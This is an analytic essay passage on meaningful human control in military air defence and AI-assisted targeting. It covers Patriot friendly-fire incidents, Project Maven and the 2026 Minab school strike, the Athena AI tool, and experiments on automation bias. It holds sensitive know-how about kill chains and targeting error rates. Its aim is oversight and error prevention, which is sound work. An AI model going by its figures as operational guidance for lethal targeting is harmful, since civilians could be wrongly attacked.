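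### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights) over the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile.

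Patriot fired on nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so roughly 82% of its engagements were correct, even though two errors in 41,000 flights is a false-alarm rate of only about 0.005%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the error rate per flight had stayed the same, more than 99% of engagements would have been correct. The Defense Science Board similarly said that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

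Although an error that occurs once in 20,000 flights is hard to catch in any affordable test, the faults behind it were much more common. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why nobody had fixed it. According to Hawley, operational tests after 1991 had also produced some of the same kinds of incident. In 1992 he had drafted a paper warning about automated air defence. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

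No published list shows which operating conditions the pre-war tests left out, but the findings suggest some. The classification criteria were not fitted to Iraq's weapons, and crews had not trained for those weapons or for false alarms. Preparations also seem not to have covered the case of a battery that was cut off from its headquarters, surrounded by thousands of friendly flights and missing some of its codes. The Defense Science Board noted that people tended to assume air defence systems routinely shared data, when the links needed for this did not exist. Tests in which every link worked would not have revealed that weakness.

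### Was the crews' control only nominal?

Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied failures involving four, including Patriot. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, they argue that automating air defence step by step has made human control "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators cannot deliberate over particular decisions because of the system's speed, its complexity and the demands on them. Second, each task handed to the machine reduces what control amounts to, until operators who once directed the weapon only supervise it. Bode and Watts describe this remaining role as "minimal but impossibly complex".

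Bode (2025) explains in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that the smaller role is also harder because operators have little to do for long periods and then must act very quickly, with a poor grasp of both the situation and the software. The general in charge of Army air defence described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bode and Watts worry that states have come to accept this role as normal without openly deciding that it is enough.

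They set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's output. They should also be able to abort the attack. The Patriot crews could abort but fell short of the three conditions. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a picture of the airspace and had learned to trust the system. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the director did not have in mind what his order would do.

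The argument is persuasive about these two crews, but Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often supervision fails. Their emphasis on speed also doesn't fully fit the Tornado case. The Patriot crew had a minute, and holding fire would probably have been enough, but they lacked a reason to do so. An army can supply that reason through better information and training.

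### The case for automation, and the Navy's practice

Hawley, a strong critic of Patriot, accepts that some attacks require a high level of automation. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who try to approve each shot will be overwhelmed. The war also showed that control can be too tight. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a unit could get that permission. In Hawley's view, the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, though fortunately no more missiles came.

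The Defense Science Board thought that new software, displays and training could give operators more control. The Army added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught soldiers to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Tests of new software still produced similar incidents, especially when events did not follow the script. The claim that training restores control is plausible, but Patriot's record gives it only modest support.

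The Navy's ship-based air defence system, Aegis, has settings much like Patriot's, including one that fires without human action, but Kahn and colleagues describe a service that prefers human decisions. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to a contact that did not reply. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no such second source of information. But the manual also said that if time was short, the crew must assume that a contact that did not reply was an enemy.

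The Navy's approach has not prevented disasters either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported it as military and descending. Trusting the system more would have helped in this case. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The downed jet's two crew members ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* cites several causes, including the stress of a Houthi drone and missile attack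 that came earlier than the crew expected.

These cases show that an armed force can choose how much to leave to the crew, and that a larger human role creates other chances for error. There are too few cases to show which service's approach is safer.

### When a veto counts as judgment

An operator with a veto exercises judgment only if they can find out when to use it. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew needed information from outside the track, such as word from a headquarters that two coalition aircraft were due on that path. Checking the same software again would not have helped, at least until the aircraft changed course.

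The person also has to know what will happen if they do nothing, what each order will set off, and how long they can safely wait. According to Hawley, under the 2003 standby rule, which seemed to give the director a stronger veto, a command he understood as "prepare" made the launchers fire. A separate, explicit order to fire would have prevented that misunderstanding, though it would have added a few seconds.

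An army also has to encourage its soldiers to use the veto. Crews whose instructors reward only fast engagement will rarely hold fire, even if the manual allows it. An army can measure this in a simulator by mixing friendly aircraft with broken IFF (identification friend or foe) into missile attacks and counting how often the crew fires at each. A crew that fires at everything the software labels a missile isn't using its veto, but one that hesitates over every target will let missiles through.

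During a salvo of ballistic missiles, even a well-trained crew may have no time to consider how many friendly aircraft are flying, whether their IFF works, or which weapons the enemy actually has. The commander then has to consider these matters before selecting automatic mode, and should answer for the result more than the soldier at the screen.

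## Project Maven: software that finds targets for human analysts

Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, first searched drone video for objects that deserved an analyst's attention. This was slower work than that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had about a minute to judge an object that seemed to be flying at them. Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines such detections with maps, intelligence records and target lists. US forces used it to prepare their February 2026 attack on Iran, in which two missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people.

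### From labelled video to target lists

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that created the Maven team and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge, according to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Because detection software learns from examples, people first had to mark the objects in a large set of images by hand. By December 2017 they had labelled 150,000 images and expected to reach a million by January (Wikipedia, *Project Maven*).

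The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes how the team labelled data, developed neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) and collected users' feedback at the same time. The labelling limited what the software could later find, since a detector whose training images include trucks but no playgrounds cannot identify a playground.

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven. Some Google employees were outraged, according to sdquebec.ca, but the work continued with other companies.

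According to Probasco, the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, runs detection algorithms on images from military and commercial satellites, maps targets and friendly forces, and carries strike requests up the chain of command. A detector alone would only draw boxes on the images. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began using the system in late 2020, in the first of a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*. CSET notes that the Pentagon has since decided to make it a "program of record", which gives it a settled place in defence planning.

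By 2026 Maven was combining more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. An entry on a Maven target list can therefore come from a years-old intelligence record or from software that detected an object in a new image. An analyst can check a detection against the image that produced it, but needs newer evidence about the place to check an old record.

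### From a detection to an approved strike

Suppose a satellite image shows a vehicle beside a barn, and the detector labels the vehicle "tank". The table takes its stages from Probasco and assigns them to the jobs that the Los Angeles Times lists from US doctrine. A targeteer is a specialist who prepares targets for attack. The division of work is illustrative because different people hold these authorities in different operations.

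| Stage | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Scans the image and highlights the vehicle | A user chooses which algorithm to run, and on which images |
| Identify | Displays the image with its label | An intelligence analyst decides whether the vehicle is a tank |
| Locate | Places the vehicle on a map | An imagery specialist decides whether the coordinates fit the vehicle and not the barn |
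| Validate | Brings together stored information about the site | Targeteers and a lawyer decide whether the tank is a lawful target and what harm to civilians to expect |
| Prioritise | Sorts the tank among other targets | Staff decide whether it matters enough to attack now |
| Assign | Helps match the target to a weapon and a firing unit | An operations officer chooses the weapon and the unit |
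| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses the strike |
| Fire | Passes the order to the unit | The launch crew fires, or stops if something is clearly wrong |
| Assess | Stores reports of the damage | Analysts judge the damage, and a commander decides whether to attack again |

A person decides at every stage, but they do not all see the same evidence. The analyst compares the label with the image. The lawyer and the commander may look at the image again, or they may rely on the label "tank" and consider only whether a tank there is worth attacking. If everyone after the analyst accepts the label, a mistaken identification passes through six more human decisions without anyone checking it again.

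### What the performance figures cover

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, March 2026) puts Maven's rate of correct identification at roughly 60%. This could mean that the software finds 60% of real targets, in which case the main effect of its misses is that the attacker loses opportunities to strike. It could also mean that only 60% of the labels it assigns are right, in which case reviewers have to catch about four wrong labels in every ten.

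The rate also changes with operating conditions. Soldiers told Probasco that an algorithm's performance fell when the weather changed. They noticed the decline and worked with the developers to improve the algorithm. They could do this because Scarlet Dragon ran on a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback. This is a good example of oversight by users, but it depended on having developers available and time to make changes.

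Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 people, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history.

The comparison is good evidence that software can remove much clerical work. Without Maven, staff collected the data, sought permission and matched weapons to targets by hand, with many chances for error. The comparison is much weaker evidence about wrongful attacks. The general who championed the project judged its progress by how efficient targeting became, and the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, where no civilians live. Probasco's study also relied mainly on interviews with people who had built or used the system. Some of the 2,000 people in the older cell presumably just passed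 information along, but others may have noticed mistakes, and the number of staff doesn't show how many did each.

### How many seconds a reviewer has

Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. An officer making all of these decisions alone would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Sharing the work helps, but less than it seems to. Twenty people have a combined 72,000 working seconds in an hour, or 72 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. If an analyst, a targeteer, a lawyer and a commander must each review every target, each has an average of 18 seconds per target. If one commander has to approve every target, that commander still has only 3.6 seconds for each, however many people work on the earlier stages.

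The same calculation works for a day. If *r* reviewers each work a 12-hour shift without breaks and share *N* approvals equally, they have an average of 43,200 × *r* / *N* seconds for each approval.

| Approvals a day | One reviewer | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 200 | 3.6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 43 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 9 seconds | 43 seconds |

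A reviewer can look at one image and read its label in 43 seconds. Comparing images from several years, searching for a school's website or asking another office about a building takes longer. A commander can calculate how many reviewers are needed from the time a proper check takes. If each check takes ten minutes, one person can do 72 in a 12-hour shift, so 1,000 approvals require 14 reviewers. A force with only two reviewers would have to cap its approvals at 144 a day or accept poorer checks.

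These are averages. A column of tanks in open desert may need only a few seconds, which leaves more time for a building in a town. Software could in principle improve oversight by doing the routine work and giving people longer to think, but if commanders use all the time saved to attack more targets, each target gets no more attention than before.

An error rate that seems tolerable can also produce many mistakes when the software proposes many targets. Suppose 2% of proposed targets are civilian sites and reviewers catch 90% of those. Reviewers would miss an average of 0.2 civilian sites in 100 proposals and 2 in 1,000. If haste cut their catch rate to 50%, they would miss 10 in 1,000.

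The laws of war require attackers to take "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including lack of time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot use lack of time as an excuse if it created the shortage by choosing a faster method. This seems right for a planned offensive, where the attacker usually picks the day and the number of targets. The argument is weaker for a unit under rocket fire, which has to find the launcher quickly whatever software it has.

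### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly used Maven together with Claude, Anthropic's large language model (software that processes and generates text), to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders using the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. The US government later barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to other companies, including OpenAI.

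Officials told Bloomberg that staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a single officer had approved 1,000 strikes during those 24 hours, they would have had about 86 seconds for each. The actual time per strike may have been longer, because staff can prepare and approve targets before a war starts.

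Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV carried, that "a human is always in the loop" for critical decisions. But according to the same report, revised US targeting doctrine foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

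On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds, at about 10:45 according to the provincial governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Livingstone gave an early count of 168 dead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer gave at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports later counts of 156 by the local prosecutor and 157, including 123 children, by investigators for a United Nations fact-finding mission.

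President Trump said on 7 March, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

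According to The New York Times, the school building had once been part of the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Guard's navy still used other buildings on the block, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. But commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

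Officials told Bloomberg that at least one US analyst detected changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to a letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), officials kept revalidating the school as a military target. The US government therefore had the correct information for almost seven years, but it did not reach the people who chose the targets.

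The old classification was entered into Maven, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already found some inconsistencies.

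The inquiry officials also pointed to staff cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon teams that mapped civilian surroundings and suggested less dangerous ways to attack, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review had become routine but was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have saved the school.

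### What remains disputed

In findings published in September, the United Nations mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, and it rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*. According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the attackers had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, which is different from knowing that children were inside. It saw reasonable grounds to call this an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime.

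Reuters reports that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits poorly with the explanation of an old database label, though both could be true if planners believed the commander was in a building they still took for part of the base. The remedies would differ, because catching outdated labels requires regular checks of the database, while a report about one person's whereabouts has to be confirmed shortly before the strike.

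The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. Officials said the inquiry, which began in March, had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the US elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a committee the report within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start until the inquiry formally ended. On 22 November, after the elections, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), from the Russian news site 72news.ru, reported that the cause of the strike had still not been announced.

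### Did classification software play a part?

There is no public evidence that software for labeling objects in images misidentified the Minab school. The reported error was in a stored intelligence record. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

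If the officials' account is accurate, Maven in the wider sense did play a part, because staff used it to quickly turn the wrong record into a recommended target. Whether it made the outcome more likely is harder to say. Armies have bombed the wrong buildings because of old data without any AI, and an order to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day would have strained a manual process too. But a slower process might not have reached the school on the first day, and staff might have looked for stale records themselves if they had not expected the software to catch them. The evidence for this over-reliance comes mainly from unnamed officials speaking to one news organisation, whose account several other outlets repeat. The officials' account is credible because they took part in the inquiry, but it is not yet confirmed.

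The strike met neither of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking failed because the site stayed on the target list after part of the base became a school. Tracing failed because some staff at Central Command thought Maven would detect outdated intelligence, while the company that made it says it was never meant to do that. A human in the loop does not fix either failure if that person sees only the old label.

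Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until safeguards exist. By contrast, several targeting experts in the report carried by NDTV hope that more AI could help, for instance by comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. The two positions are closer than they sound, because software that can only raise doubts about a target serves a different purpose from software that proposes one.

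### Athena AI: flagging what a force may not attack

Athena AI is an Australian tool designed to flag people and objects that are legally protected from attack, such as surrendering soldiers and hospitals. It can make the same two kinds of error as software that finds targets, but with the opposite consequences. If it misses a protected person or object, a force may attack them, and if it flags a lawful target as protected, the force may spare it.

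| Error | Tool that finds targets | Tool that flags protected people and objects |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | It labels a civilian truck "tank", and the people inside may die unless a reviewer notices | It labels a tank "ambulance", and the force may hold back an attack it was entitled to make |
| Miss | It overlooks a tank, which may go on to kill friendly soldiers | It overlooks a hospital, and patients may die unless a reviewer notices |

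A force that wants to spare civilians should therefore set a high threshold for the label "tank" in its target finder and a low threshold for "hospital" in its protective tool. The low threshold produces extra false alarms, which take time to review. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are protected, and the tool catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 19, misses 1 and raises 49 false alarms. At ten minutes each, the 68 flags take one reviewer about 11 hours. Checking all 1,000 proposals with the same care would take about 167 hours, so the tool helps reviewers spend their limited time on the proposals that most need checking.

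The danger is that reviewers may stop checking targets the tool hasn't flagged. Suppose that without the tool they would catch half of the 20 protected sites, so 10 would be attacked. If they use the tool, act on every correct flag and check nothing else, only the 1 site it misses is attacked. But if smoke and damaged buildings cut the tool's catch rate to 40%, it misses 12 sites, and more are attacked than without the tool. If reviewers kept checking the unflagged targets and still caught half of the protected sites among them, 6 would be attacked instead of 12.

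At Minab, painted walls and a football pitch were visible from above, and a protective tool might have detected them. It could have helped only if someone had given it a recent image, its training had covered schools, and a person with authority to remove the target had seen the warning. A surrendering soldier is a harder case because his status can change in a second, after the image is taken. An army could adapt the simulator test for Patriot crews to such a tool by including protected sites and people that the tool has missed.

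## Experiments on whether people correct a wrong classification

A human reviewer makes targeting safer only by rejecting wrong classifications more often than right ones. Researchers measure this by having people classify an object, showing them a machine's classification, and asking them to classify the object again. People may accept wrong advice (automation bias) or reject advice they should trust (algorithm aversion).

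Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an analyst approves a truck that the machine has labelled "tank". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as can happen when a safety driver stops watching the road. Experiments that ask people for a second judgment after the machine's advice capture only errors of commission.

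### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

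A supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

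Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the influence of the advice because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Advice that is randomly right half the time will disagree with half of all answers, regardless of how accurate those answers are. If people almost never changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

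In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. But when the adviser was still being tested, they followed the AI more often than the human. The researchers suggest that people may prefer even unfinished software to an analyst prone to human error.

Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on the AI varied with people's background in AI, which they measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those close to the average, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn relate this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. There is less evidence about people with the most background, since only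 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. A better measure is the share of changes that corrected a mistake. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

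### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) presented their task as drone warfare. They showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 trials, eight grey aerial images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for "enemy" and four with one for "ally". One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked "enemy" or "ally". A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant chose again, then either fired a missile or withdrew.

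| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online participants were less accurate than if they had guessed at random. When the robot agreed, participants in both experiments kept their answer about 98% of the time. The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine displayed its disagreement in a text box, so the result may also apply to ordinary computer screens.

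Reversing was not necessarily unreasonable given what the participants believed. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and the robot 85%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

0.28 × 0.85 / (0.28 × 0.85 + 0.72 × 0.15) ≈ 69%,

so the person should switch. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was better than they were. On a five-point scale, the online group rated its ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85, although the robot had told them it could be wrong and nobody had shown them any evidence of its accuracy. An army can address this mistake by telling reviewers how often the software has been wrong in conditions like the present ones.

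Holbrook and colleagues write that their task was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets. The symbol had disappeared, so participants could check the robot's answer only against their memory, whereas an analyst can look at the image again. The participants were not selected for military expertise, and no one's life depended on their answers. An army would hopefully reject software that gives random advice. But even software that scores well in tests may show a reviewer mostly wrong labels if real targets are rare, so the experiment is still relevant to such software.

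More encouragingly, participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", so people may be more likely to resist a machine's mistaken advice to kill than its mistaken advice to hold fire.

### Cadets did better, with reservations

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found a difference between military cadets and the public, although Horowitz and Kahn had earlier argued that the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task from the earlier survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from that survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

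In the easier rounds with AI advice, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% when they counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The level of testing had little effect on the young members of the public.

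This is good evidence that some future officers resist bad advice better than their civilian peers, but weaker evidence that military training is the reason. West Point selects its students, and the researchers compared these American cadets with people from nine countries surveyed three years earlier. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the comparison group's 52%. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but not for everything that leads a person to West Point. Neither group faced real danger, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

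Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds respectively. These figures probably overstate distrust. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so cadets received AI advice in about 524 rounds. The reported total is close to that, at 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

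Another experiment with cadets is less reassuring about their independence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a command simulation. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of the cadets with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human one changed their answer. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians.

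The dilemma had no correct answer, so changing an answer was not an error. Some cadets might have changed theirs simply because they were asked again, and Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice. Still, the results suggest that cadets who seldom accept a wrong aircraft label may be easier to sway on whether an attack justifies the civilian deaths it would cause, which is the kind of question a commander faces when judging proportionality.

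### Trained specialists

Sonar operators who look for threats on the seabed do a job much closer to military target classification. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in this work. The researchers added artificial targets to sonar images from practice missions. Software circled possible targets, and the operators scrolled through the images and accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, as the Navy's real equipment does, but the real equipment's error rates are secret.

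Smith and colleagues defined misuse as the share of wrong circles that an operator accepted, and disuse as the share of correct circles that the operator rejected. An operator who accepts every circle therefore has 100% misuse and no disuse. Operators also had to search for targets the software had missed, so they could make errors of omission, which the aircraft experiment could not measure.

The operators completed four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. As they tired, their accuracy with the software stayed stable, but they trusted it less and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This matters because commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to check or destroy an object. The stable accuracy doesn't prove that the software protected the operators from fatigue, because they worked without it only once, while still rested.

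Radiologists also search images for rare and dangerous objects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

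| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose how often they were wrong, so the figures cannot predict error rates in a hospital, let alone in a targeting cell. But they give strong reason not to assume that a trained analyst will notice a wrong label. The experiment also began with a run of correct suggestions, which resembles a unit's experience when it first uses software in easy conditions and later moves it somewhere harder.

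### Explanations and confidence scores

Designers often propose having software explain its classifications, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led to the label. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Highlighting a supposed gun barrel is therefore useful if it makes the analyst check whether the object is a barrel, but harmful if the analyst takes the highlighting as proof.

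Confidence scores could direct people's attention to doubtful classifications. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers that were both 80% accurate, one of which estimated its own competence better and used that estimate to request help. In the first round of tests, people trusted this classifier about 34% more, relied on it less when it was wrong and interfered less when it was right. The principle is sensible, but each round had only eight participants. A score also gives no protection when a classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, which can easily happen with an object that was missing from its training images.

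A reviewer's confidence is not a dependable sign that a classification is correct. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the software on, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not vary with whether the software was right. Together with the sonar operators' results, this is a reason not to use a tired analyst's certainty to decide whether a target needs a second check.

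### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI among people planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone and aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and many still abandoned that answer. Judging first is therefore not enough, at least when people are unsure and have no way to check.

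If the software stores the analyst's first answer, there is a record of each image on which the analyst and the software disagreed, and a rule can send those images to a second analyst who has seen neither answer. In the laboratory drone experiment, participants' first answers were right 72% of the time, so overwriting them destroyed good information. The rule would take extra time, and it would not catch cases in which the analyst and the software make the same mistake.

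### Inserted test cases

A force could also add images with known answers to an analyst's normal work, some of them deliberately mislabeled. None of these experiments tested this remedy, though Smith and colleagues showed that researchers can embed realistic targets in real sonar data.

Indirect evidence suggests that inserted cases might keep analysts alert, because they would make both wrong classifications and targets more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Research that Smith and colleagues discuss also shows that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

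The more certain benefit of inserting errors is that the force can measure how often analysts catch them, but a precise estimate takes many cases. If an analyst catches 16 of 20 inserted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Catching 160 of 200 narrows the range to about 74% to 85%. The force also needs a reliable way to remove each inserted false target before it reaches anyone who could order an attack.

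### Warnings and training

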